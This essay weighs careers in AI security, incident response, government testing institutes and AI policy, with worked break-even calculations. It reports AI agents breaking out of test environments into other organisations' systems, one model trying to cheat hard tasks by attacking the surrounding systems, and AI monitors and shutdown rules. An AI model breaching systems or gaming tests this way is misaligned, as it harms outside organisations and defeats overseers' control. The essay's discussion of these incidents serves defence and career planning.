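*Weights* are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Security that prevents this theft also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also sets the goal of preventing sabotage and manipulation of models, which matters if someone wants a model to secretly serve them.

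Some applied security work helps only against people, so somebody who specialises in it is betting that misuse, rather than misalignment, is the main risk. One example is catching spies. In October, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Another is keeping outsiders away from a restricted model, which Anthropic failed to do with Mythos after a chain of breaches at outside suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*). Neither task does much to contain a misaligned model.

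Engineers who secure the systems where agents are trained and tested are mostly guarding against the agents themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that any single control may fail, so the company is adding separate barriers around the code and the network, with alarms on both. An outside attacker who got into a test machine would meet the same barriers.

The job also includes checking the wording of prompts, though, which is unfamiliar to most network engineers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and this false statement may have led them to treat real companies as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

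Incident response is the applied security skill that transfers best between misuse and misalignment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff fixed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. They did this without knowing who or what had sent the attacking AI agents, and they would have done much the same if a criminal gang had sent them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also credits replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, but finds that conventional detection tools work poorly against attacks by AI agents.

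Responders at the AI company where an incident starts also have to decide whether to stop a training run, and they may need to read thousands of lines of a model's reasoning to learn what it was trying to achieve. Some new state laws require them to report the incident within hours.

People who defend power grids, hospitals or widely used open-source software mostly protect them from criminals and hostile states. OpenAI expects such attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents soon. Ordinary defensive work might also have kept Anthropic's models out of the three organisations, since Anthropic says they got in by exploiting basic weaknesses. More secure software is useful whichever company leads AI in 2040. The browser maker Mozilla has used Mythos to fix hundreds of vulnerabilities, which benefits everyone who runs Mozilla's software.

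People who measure cyber capabilities help companies decide which safeguards a model needs against malicious users and against the model itself. They need to test a model's behavior as well as its skill, because a skilled model may or may not attack systems it shouldn't. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test itself after the breach and had trained Astra to stay within its limits, so it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat the test.

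Testers also need to know about containment, because all the break-ins described above happened during tests. Anthropic now wants its partners to check isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and watch the model's actions as they happen.

### Who the companies moved into security

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April, more than three months before it discovered the break-ins. It did this because Mythos had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers and the company's own use of agents was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers moved too, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

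OpenAI made a similar move in August, reassigning a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. That figure comes from one unnamed person in the Reuters investigation, which gives no headcount. In early November OpenAI said it was planning another "internal security sprint".

There is less evidence on new jobs. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists in July, but the summary was written by AI and may be unreliable. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly closed a team in August that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A person who wants to measure dangerous capabilities probably faces a greater risk of losing her job than one who protects the company's secrets.

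### Would somebody else do the work?

The reassignments show strong demand for security and how quickly a rich company can meet it. A company that can find 150 engineers within weeks doesn't depend on one more applicant. It also has commercial reasons to pay for security, since a thief could sell its models to a rival and a breach could upset customers or disrupt a stock market listing. OpenAI also sells cybersecurity, and *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reports that the company hired a new head of sales for that business in October.

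A new hire may also speed up AI development. After the breach, OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs until engineers had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One more engineer would have made those jobs safer but would also have restarted them sooner. If she replaced an engineer who had been reassigned from product work, that engineer could return to building products. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should subtract this speedup from the good she expects to do.

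But companies have weaker commercial reasons to buy security that prevents harm to others, at least until the publicity and the pauses make that harm expensive for them. OpenAI says the July breach affected none of its customer data, products or services, while Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

Even the secrets may get less protection than they need. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Three people said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its test sandboxes, though OpenAI says it now does.

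Anthropic's spring effort is better evidence, because the company itself describes the gap. The engineers limited access to model weights and customer data, blocked most outgoing traffic and tightened the isolation of running programs. The effort had around 150 extra people, but Anthropic admits that they overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its models got into other organisations' systems during those evaluations, through internet access left open by mistake. Evaluations were the most relevant place to look, and an applicant who would have thought to check them could have added far more than another capable engineer working through the same list.

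The argument for joining an AI company therefore applies mainly to people who have both security experience and knowledge of AI systems. OpenAI concluded from the breach that responding to misbehaving agents can require expertise in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers think few experts work on the security problems specific to AI. When Anthropic recruited people to prevent misuse, in *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, it asked for a strong background in machine learning but didn't require safety experience. That suggests it found knowledge of AI, which many good security engineers lack, harder to teach than safety.

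None of this shows how many such people exist or how many posts they could fill. The missed warning in May may not have been due to a shortage of skill. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the message board, and a clear rule about whom to tell might have been enough. OpenAI's remedy is largely organisational, with set triggers for raising an alarm and named people who can stop a run. A security expert and an alignment expert who talk to each other could do as well as two people who each know both subjects. I expect the shortage is real but smaller than the July failures suggest.

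### How much of the work AI already does

AI is getting better at attacking computer systems very quickly. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025). Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

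These scores don't measure how much of a defender's job AI can do. The best evidence on that comes from Hugging Face, whose staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, finishing in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran an openly available model on their own machines. A responder who had already prepared such a model would have saved time during the investigation.

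According to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, an AI agent found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*). Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that he wouldn't have known offhand how to configure many of the settings it fixed. But a personal website is much easier to secure than a company's training cluster.

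OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It already has AI monitors examine its agents' reasoning and actions, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. OpenAI calculates that if these monitors had been running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before it happened. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Eventually, OpenAI wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without human involvement.

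People who spend most of their day reading logs could therefore become much less valuable within a few years. Judgment is harder to hand over, although people aren't always good at it. Anthropic found, for example, that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

Automation probably reduces the value of human defenders more in a misuse-dominated scenario than in one dominated by misalignment. If the attackers are people, a company can safely give most of the defence to its best model. If the company suspects that the model is working against it, it can't rely on that model to investigate and would have to use weaker models or people. Experienced human responders may therefore stay useful for longest in the misalignment scenario, even though their profession seemed least relevant there.

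### An incident responder with three options

Ines has spent ten years responding to break-ins at a cloud provider. She has never trained a model. She could do the same work at an AI company, join a government institute that tests AI models, or retrain as an alignment researcher.

She could help immediately at an AI company. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants hosted outside the company's own site, describes a team that responds to threats ranging from external attacks to insiders. She would also be on site when somebody had to stop a run. But the salary attracts other experienced responders, and the company can reassign engineers if it can't fill the role.

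A government institute usually pays less, may spend months vetting her and may hire only citizens, so it probably has fewer good candidates. Its work can affect several companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with materially improving the company's security. The institutes also need responders for their own tests. In August the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

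An institute can examine only what a company shows it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse the July breach, but only the events of 7–13 July. That left out the warning in May and the response on 5 July, the two things an experienced responder would most want to examine. Ines should ask the institute what access it has before she accepts a post there.

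The figures below are invented, on the assumption that she starts looking in January 2027 and that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 in the fast and misuse scenarios and by the end of 2035 in the slow one. Each post is aimed at the fast misalignment scenario, and carry-over applies to each month's value.

| | AI company | Government institute | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
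| Months until she is useful | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| Her output per month | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Output of whoever would otherwise take the post | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| What she adds per month | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Carry-over to misuse | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Carry-over to the slow scenario | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Total added, fast misalignment | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Total added, misuse | 32 | 42 | 0 |
| Total added, slow | 83 | 238 | 34 |

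Ines would produce the most at the company, but she adds more at the institute in every scenario because the company has a better substitute for her than the institute does. Little of her work at the company would carry over to the slow scenario, since by 2035 another company may lead and AI may be doing much of the routine analysis.

The result depends heavily on the company's other candidate. If he knew nothing about AI systems and would produce 6 units a month instead of 8, Ines would add 80 units at the company and 60 at the institute in the fast misalignment scenario, and 64 and 42 in the misuse scenario. The institute would still be better in the slow scenario, by 238 units to 166. In the fast misalignment scenario, the company is the better choice whenever its other candidate would produce fewer than 7 units a month. That comparison assumes the rejected candidates do nothing else useful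 against AI risk. If the company's runner-up would go on to secure a hospital, that would count in favour of Ines taking the company's post.

Retraining comes last in every row. If AI research is automated by the end of 2028, Ines finishes her training just as it stops mattering, however talented she is. In the slow scenario, she would have to add about 3.5 units a month more than her replacement to match the institute, which is seven times what the table assumes. She might do that if she were exceptional, but her ten years of responding to break-ins are little evidence that she would be.

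Ines does need to learn how AI agents behave, because that would separate her from the company's other candidates. She can quickly find out how much she has left to learn. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of the July breach, and a friend could give her only the entries up to 5 July. She would write down what she would check before letting the tests resume, then ask an alignment researcher what she had missed.

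## Making the choice: break-even calculation, tests and review dates

Ines's best option was the same in every scenario, so she could choose it without deciding how likely each scenario was. The technology lawyer has to estimate those likelihoods, because alignment research may do more good in a fast misalignment scenario and policy work may do more in the others.

### The break-even rule

Let *S* be a job's leverage multiplied by probability and added up over the scenarios, and let *f* be her fit for the job. As before, the job's value to her is *f* × *S*, so policy is the better choice if

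$$\frac{f_{\text{policy}}}{f_{\text{research}}} > \frac{S_{\text{research}}}{S_{\text{policy}}}$$

The left side is her *fit ratio*, her fit for policy divided by her fit for research. The right side is the *break-even ratio*, the fit ratio at which both jobs would do equal good.

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI takes over AI research within a few years, and that misalignment would be the main danger in half of those cases. The fast misalignment scenario then has a probability of 0.3, and slow and misuse-dominated scenarios share the other 0.7. In the fast scenario, alignment research has leverage *L* and policy a fifth as much. In the others, policy has leverage 1 and alignment research 0.5. The sums are

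$$S_{\text{research}} = 0.3L + 0.35 \qquad S_{\text{policy}} = 0.06L + 0.7$$

| *L* | Alignment research | Policy | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 1.30 | 2.58 |

If *L* is 1, she should choose policy even if she fits it slightly worse than research. For policy to be the better choice at higher values, she must fit it more than 1.42 times as well as research if *L* is 3, and more than 2.58 times as well if *L* is 10. She should include the top row because Forethought has argued that short timelines don't obviously have more leverage.

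As *L* grows, the constants 0.35 and 0.7 matter less, and the break-even ratio approaches 0.3/0.06, or 5. Neither a larger *L* nor a higher probability of the fast scenario can push the ratio past 5, because policy achieves 0.2 times as much as alignment research in that scenario. With these carry-over figures, someone whose fit for policy is more than five times her fit for alignment research should choose policy whatever she believes about timelines.

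The limit exists only because a higher *L* also makes policy more useful in the fast scenario. That is reasonable if *L* is high because the fast world is dangerous and few people are preparing for it, since both jobs are then more useful. But if *L* is high only because alignment researchers can now test their methods on realistic models, policy work is no more useful than before. The lawyer's original comparison fits this second case, since it gave regulation a fixed value of 0.2 in the fast world. With that assumption there is no upper limit, and the break-even ratio at an *L* of 10 is 4.4 instead of 2.58.

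The lawyer first put her fit at 2 for regulation and 0.2 for alignment research, a ratio of 10, which would be enough to choose policy. But tests and track records predict performance only weakly, so more cautious estimates might be 1.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 2. With those estimates, policy is still better if *L* is 1 or 3, but research is better if *L* is 10. The break-even value of *L* is about 5.8.

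The rule also assumes that her fit is the same in every scenario, which isn't true if she has to retrain. Suppose she would eventually be an average researcher, with a fit of 1 in the slow and misuse-dominated worlds but only 0.1 in the fast one. The value of her research is then 0.03*L* + 0.35, which is exactly half of what an average policy entrant achieves, however large *L* is.

### Which input matters most

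The next table starts from an *L* of 3, where the break-even ratio is 1.42, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even ratio if halved | Break-even ratio if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fast scenario | 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.63 |
| *L* | 3 | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| Leverage of research in the other scenarios | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Policy's share of *L* in the fast scenario | 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.18 |

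The probability affects the break-even ratio most, and informed people disagree about it by more than a factor of two. But an error in fit matters more than an equal percentage error in any other input. If she overstates her fit for policy by 10%, her fit ratio is 10% too high, whereas a 10% error in the probability moves the break-even ratio by about 7%, and a 10% error in *L* moves it by about 5%.

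Policy's share of *L* has the smallest effect in the table, but it is the input she can most easily change, by picking a different legal job. At an *L* of 10, if enforcing existing rules achieves half as much as alignment research in the fast scenario, the break-even ratio is 1.52. If she instead drafts new statutes that achieve only a twentieth as much as the research, the ratio rises to 3.94. At a fit ratio of 2, she should therefore choose enforcement over research, but research over drafting.

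### When waiting does more good

Leverage can also favour the longer scenario. A first-year university student published a calculation comparing a sprint into technical alignment research with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps help the field grow.

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint into research | 5 | 2 |
| Study and field-building | 0 | 50 |

If the two timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 and the slower path 25. At an 80% chance of short timelines, the slower path still wins, by 10 to 4.4. The two paths are worth the same when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*), which puts the probability of short timelines at 48/53, or about 91%. The student finds it worrying that anyone would be that confident about something so uncertain.

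The student admits to making up the numbers. They are estimates of what one particular person would achieve, so they already include fit, and multiplying them by fit would count it twice. Much of the 50 also comes from several years of growing skill rather than from the leverage of a typical entrant.

The result depends heavily on the value of 50 for field-building. If field-building is worth 50 only when it succeeds, and it succeeds half the time, the break-even probability falls to 82%. If work in short timelines also has three times the leverage the student assumed, making the sprint worth 15, the break-even probability falls to 61%, and some forecasters think short timelines are more likely than that.

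Ord's view is close to the student's, though he gives short timelines more weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepts Greenblatt's reasons for thinking that early work has extra leverage, and says he may have focused too much on the risk of finishing late. But he denies that those reasons apply equally to everyone. He thinks it is very reasonable for someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI policy post by 2035 to try for it. He adds that a person who has already spent a year on such a path may have an unusually good chance of succeeding, which favours staying on it.

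### Finding the number that would change the answer

The lawyer can choose without precise inputs if no value she finds believable would change her choice. With a fit ratio of 2, an *L* of 3 and a probability of 0.3, she should choose policy. The next table shows how far each input would have to move, on its own, before research became the better choice.

| Input | Her estimate | Research is better if it is |
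|---|---|---|
| Fit ratio | 2 | below 1.42 |
| Probability of the fast scenario | 30% | above 45% |
| *L* | 3 | above 5.8 |
| Leverage of research in the other scenarios | 0.5 | above 1.23 |
| Policy's share of *L* in the fast scenario | 0.2 | no value |

She doesn't need to worry about the last two rows. For research to win, it would have to do more good than policy in slow and misuse-dominated worlds, which she doesn't believe, and policy would win even if it achieved nothing in the fast world. The other three estimates could plausibly be wrong, but only her fit is easy to test.

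She can estimate what a test is worth before she does it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that her fit for research is 1.2, the same as for policy, and that otherwise it is 0.45. Her average fit for research is still 0.6. Policy is worth 1.2 × 0.88, or 1.06. If she knew her fit for certain, she would choose research in the one case in five where it is worth 1.5, and policy otherwise, which would raise the average to 1.14. That 8% gain is worth about five months over five years of work, so a four-week project is worth doing if it captures at least about a fifth of the gain. If her work can matter for only one more year, even knowing her fit for certain would gain her only about a month, so she should test it in the evenings, if at all.

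### Todd's playbook and how long it takes

Todd gave Qureshi a five-part playbook for moving into work on AI risk within months. The lawyer could use it to test her ranking while she looks for a job.

1. Take a crash course. Todd suggests 11 essential readings and a course from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. The lawyer should finish it able to defend her own probabilities.
2. Identify a path. The main ones are operations, communications and policy, and technical research.
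3. Talk to people at the organisations she might join, and ask how somebody with her skills could help. They may suggest a job that isn't on her list.
4. Apply broadly, including to the growing number of fellowships that bring people into the field.
5. Complete a portfolio project. If she does one for a regulator and one for a research group, she can compare the results.

Switching to AI safety may take longer than a few months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who expected to need a few years but found a policy job three months after leaving software. The engineer warns that the story may not apply to anyone else. The move can be hard even for experienced people. *New talent is coming to AI safety*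 reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields including law and policy, who described it as the most complicated career transition they had made.

The number of applications can be discouraging too. The career changer in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reviewed 73 openings in the first four months of 2025 and applied for 27 of them. These applications led to seven work tests and eight interviews with five organisations. The whole search included 50 rejections. The work tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510, about $56 an hour, so employers paid for a test of fit the applicant needed anyway.

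These are single stories, mostly from people who got in, and people who gave up are less likely to write about it. The lawyer could aim for three months but save enough for twelve.

Her first step should be one she can undo, unless an irreversible one is much better. She could take a secondment to a regulator and keep her place at the firm, or do a small research project at weekends. If she resigned to retrain, she would lose her income and perhaps clients, and in the first month she would learn little that she couldn't learn from a weekend project. She should also check which later options a step would limit. She could easily leave an AI company after a year, but a regulator may then keep her away from cases that involve that company.

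### The fallback plan and the fear of regret

Even a job offer doesn't guarantee that the job will work out. 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that placed 20,000 people and found that about 40% of the senior hires had left within 18 months. The employers had chosen these people carefully and understood the jobs well.

The lawyer should therefore write down what she will do if no suitable offer comes within a year, or if the job goes badly. She could return to private practice, donate part of her salary and answer public consultations on AI rules. For people who keep their present jobs, Todd also suggests correcting common misconceptions about AI and building political support for a pause in its development. He thinks companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, so a lawyer who can explain to a legislator how a pause would work might still do a lot of good. Having a fallback also makes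 it safer to try for a difficult job.

A fallback limits the damage if she fails, but it shouldn't turn into a habit of choosing whatever she would regret least. Ord thinks many people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if transformative AI arrived just before the end. He gives the example of finishing a manuscript after three and a half years and seeing it arrive while the publisher is typesetting the book. He would regret the project enormously, but it could still have been the right choice when he started.

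The lawyer's own numbers show how far the two approaches can differ. Fit is 1.2 for policy and 0.6 for research, and *L* is 3.

| | Fast misalignment | Slow or misuse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Policy | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

If she chooses policy and the fast scenario comes true, she will have done 1.08 less good than she could have. If she chooses research and it doesn't, the shortfall is 0.90. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall would choose research, although policy does 41% more good in expectation.

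Ord says that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding this way, which is a little too strong. Decision theorists do study rules for minimising the largest regret, mostly for cases where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. The lawyer's probabilities are rough, but she doesn't think the scenarios are equally likely, and this rule would ignore how likely she thinks each one is. If she weighted each regret by its probability and added up the results, she would rank the jobs in the same order as she would by expected value.

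### Motivation and burnout

The lawyer would produce nothing in a job after leaving it, so she has to estimate how long she would stay in each one. Suppose she would stay for 80% of the planned time in policy but only 50% in research, because she dislikes debugging. Her effective fit ratio rises from 2 to 3.2, and policy is then the better choice even at an *L* of 10. She should make this adjustment only if her estimates of fit cover just how well she would work while in the job. If they already cover her long-run output, she would be counting her dislike of debugging twice.

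The pace of work matters in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a punishing schedule gives her a 4% chance each month of burning out and stopping for good, compared with 1% on a sustainable one.

| Period | Expected months of work, punishing schedule | Expected months of work, sustainable schedule | Extra monthly output needed to justify the punishing schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
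| 1 year | 9.7 | 11.4 | 17% |
| 3 years | 19.3 | 30.4 | 58% |

The punishing schedule might be worth it if she were certain that the next year would decide everything, but she isn't certain of any date, and few people could produce 58% more for three years. Burnout also does harm that the table leaves out. Her colleagues have to take over her work, and she may be less effective if she returns.

80,000 Hours finds that how engaging the work is from hour to hour is the best predictor of job satisfaction, far better than status. It also describes an analysis of the Terman study, which followed more than 1,000 gifted men throughout their lives from 1921. Men with "enterprising" personalities who took the high-pressure jobs that seemed to suit them were more likely to burn out and die younger. This was one unusual group from a century ago, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an ambitious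 person will thrive under constant urgency.

Working on the problem may also make people feel better. Todd told Qureshi that he feels less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. The lawyer can check during the secondment whether this is true for her, because reading alarming reports all day may make someone more stressed.

### Review dates and triggers

The lawyer should decide in advance when she will reconsider and what would make her do so sooner. If she starts a secondment at New York's AI office in April 2027, she might set the review for September. By then the office should have received two rounds of summaries from companies about their internal use, and she will know whether anyone acted on them.

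The values that would change her answer also make good triggers. Between reviews, she could keep a short list like this one.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Her probability for the fast misalignment scenario passes 45% and stays there for three months | Repeat the comparison, starting with legal jobs that help sooner |
| An independent grader puts her research project well above those of most applicants | Estimate the fit ratio again and see whether it is below 1.42 |
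| Congress or a court blocks the laws her office enforces | Look at European, federal and auditing jobs |
| Nobody has used anything she wrote in six months | Ask for different work, then look for another office |
| Her savings fall to three months of expenses | Use the fallback plan |

The probability trigger is hard to reach because she thinks misalignment would be the main danger in only half of the cases where AI automates AI research early. If new evidence raised her probability of early automation from 60% to 80%, her probability of the fast misalignment scenario would rise only from 30% to 40%. She would need to be about 90% sure of early automation to pass 45%, unless she also became more worried about misalignment.

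When an event does trigger a review, she has to count the cost of moving. Suppose her work can matter for another *T* months and a move would cost her *k* of them. The new job must then do more good each month than the old one by a factor of more than

$$\frac{T}{T-k}$$

With five years left, a new job must be 1.11 times as good as the current one to make up for six months lost in moving. With two years left, it must be 1.33 times as good. Two years of retraining would require a job 1.67 times as good with five years left, and no job could make up for it with only two. A lawyer who learns that she has less time than she thought should therefore usually look first for a more urgent job within law.

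### Signs of a bad decision

Counting neglectedness twice is a mistake that is easier to spot in how someone reaches a decision than in the decision itself. Multiplier's figure of 3 for early work already reflects how few people are doing it. If the lawyer doubles it because the field looks empty, *L* becomes 6 and the break-even ratio rises from 1.42 to 2.03. With a fit ratio of 2, which falls between those values, she would change careers only because of the double counting.

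People also use leverage to override clear evidence that a job doesn't suit them. The lawyer might do badly on three research tests and then decide that the fast scenario matters even more than she thought. Test results aren't evidence about a scenario's leverage, so if her estimate of *L* rises whenever her estimate of fit falls, she has probably already chosen research and is looking for reasons. Asking somebody else to write down *L* before the results arrive would help.

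People can use fit as an excuse to stay in their current work. The lawyer may be twice as good as the typical entrant at drafting software contracts, a fit of 2, but if that work has an *S* of 0.05, her value there is 0.1. At a regulator, with a fit of 1 and an *S* of 0.88, it would be 0.88. Someone who rejects a job without being able to describe an ordinary day in it hasn't really estimated her fit for it. 80,000 Hours often sees people rule out whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what anyone there does.

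Changing jobs whenever forecasts change may be the most tempting mistake in a year like 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back towards shorter timelines. Someone who had left a research post for a ten-year policy programme after the first shift would have wanted to return within months. An experienced lawyer needs three to nine months to become useful in enforcement, so two such moves could take up a whole year.

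Ignoring forecasts would be just as bad. A person who decided in 2023 that AI was decades away, and hasn't checked since, may be spending years on a qualification she will never use. With a review date and a written trigger, the lawyer can take a forecast seriously without having to act on it immediately.
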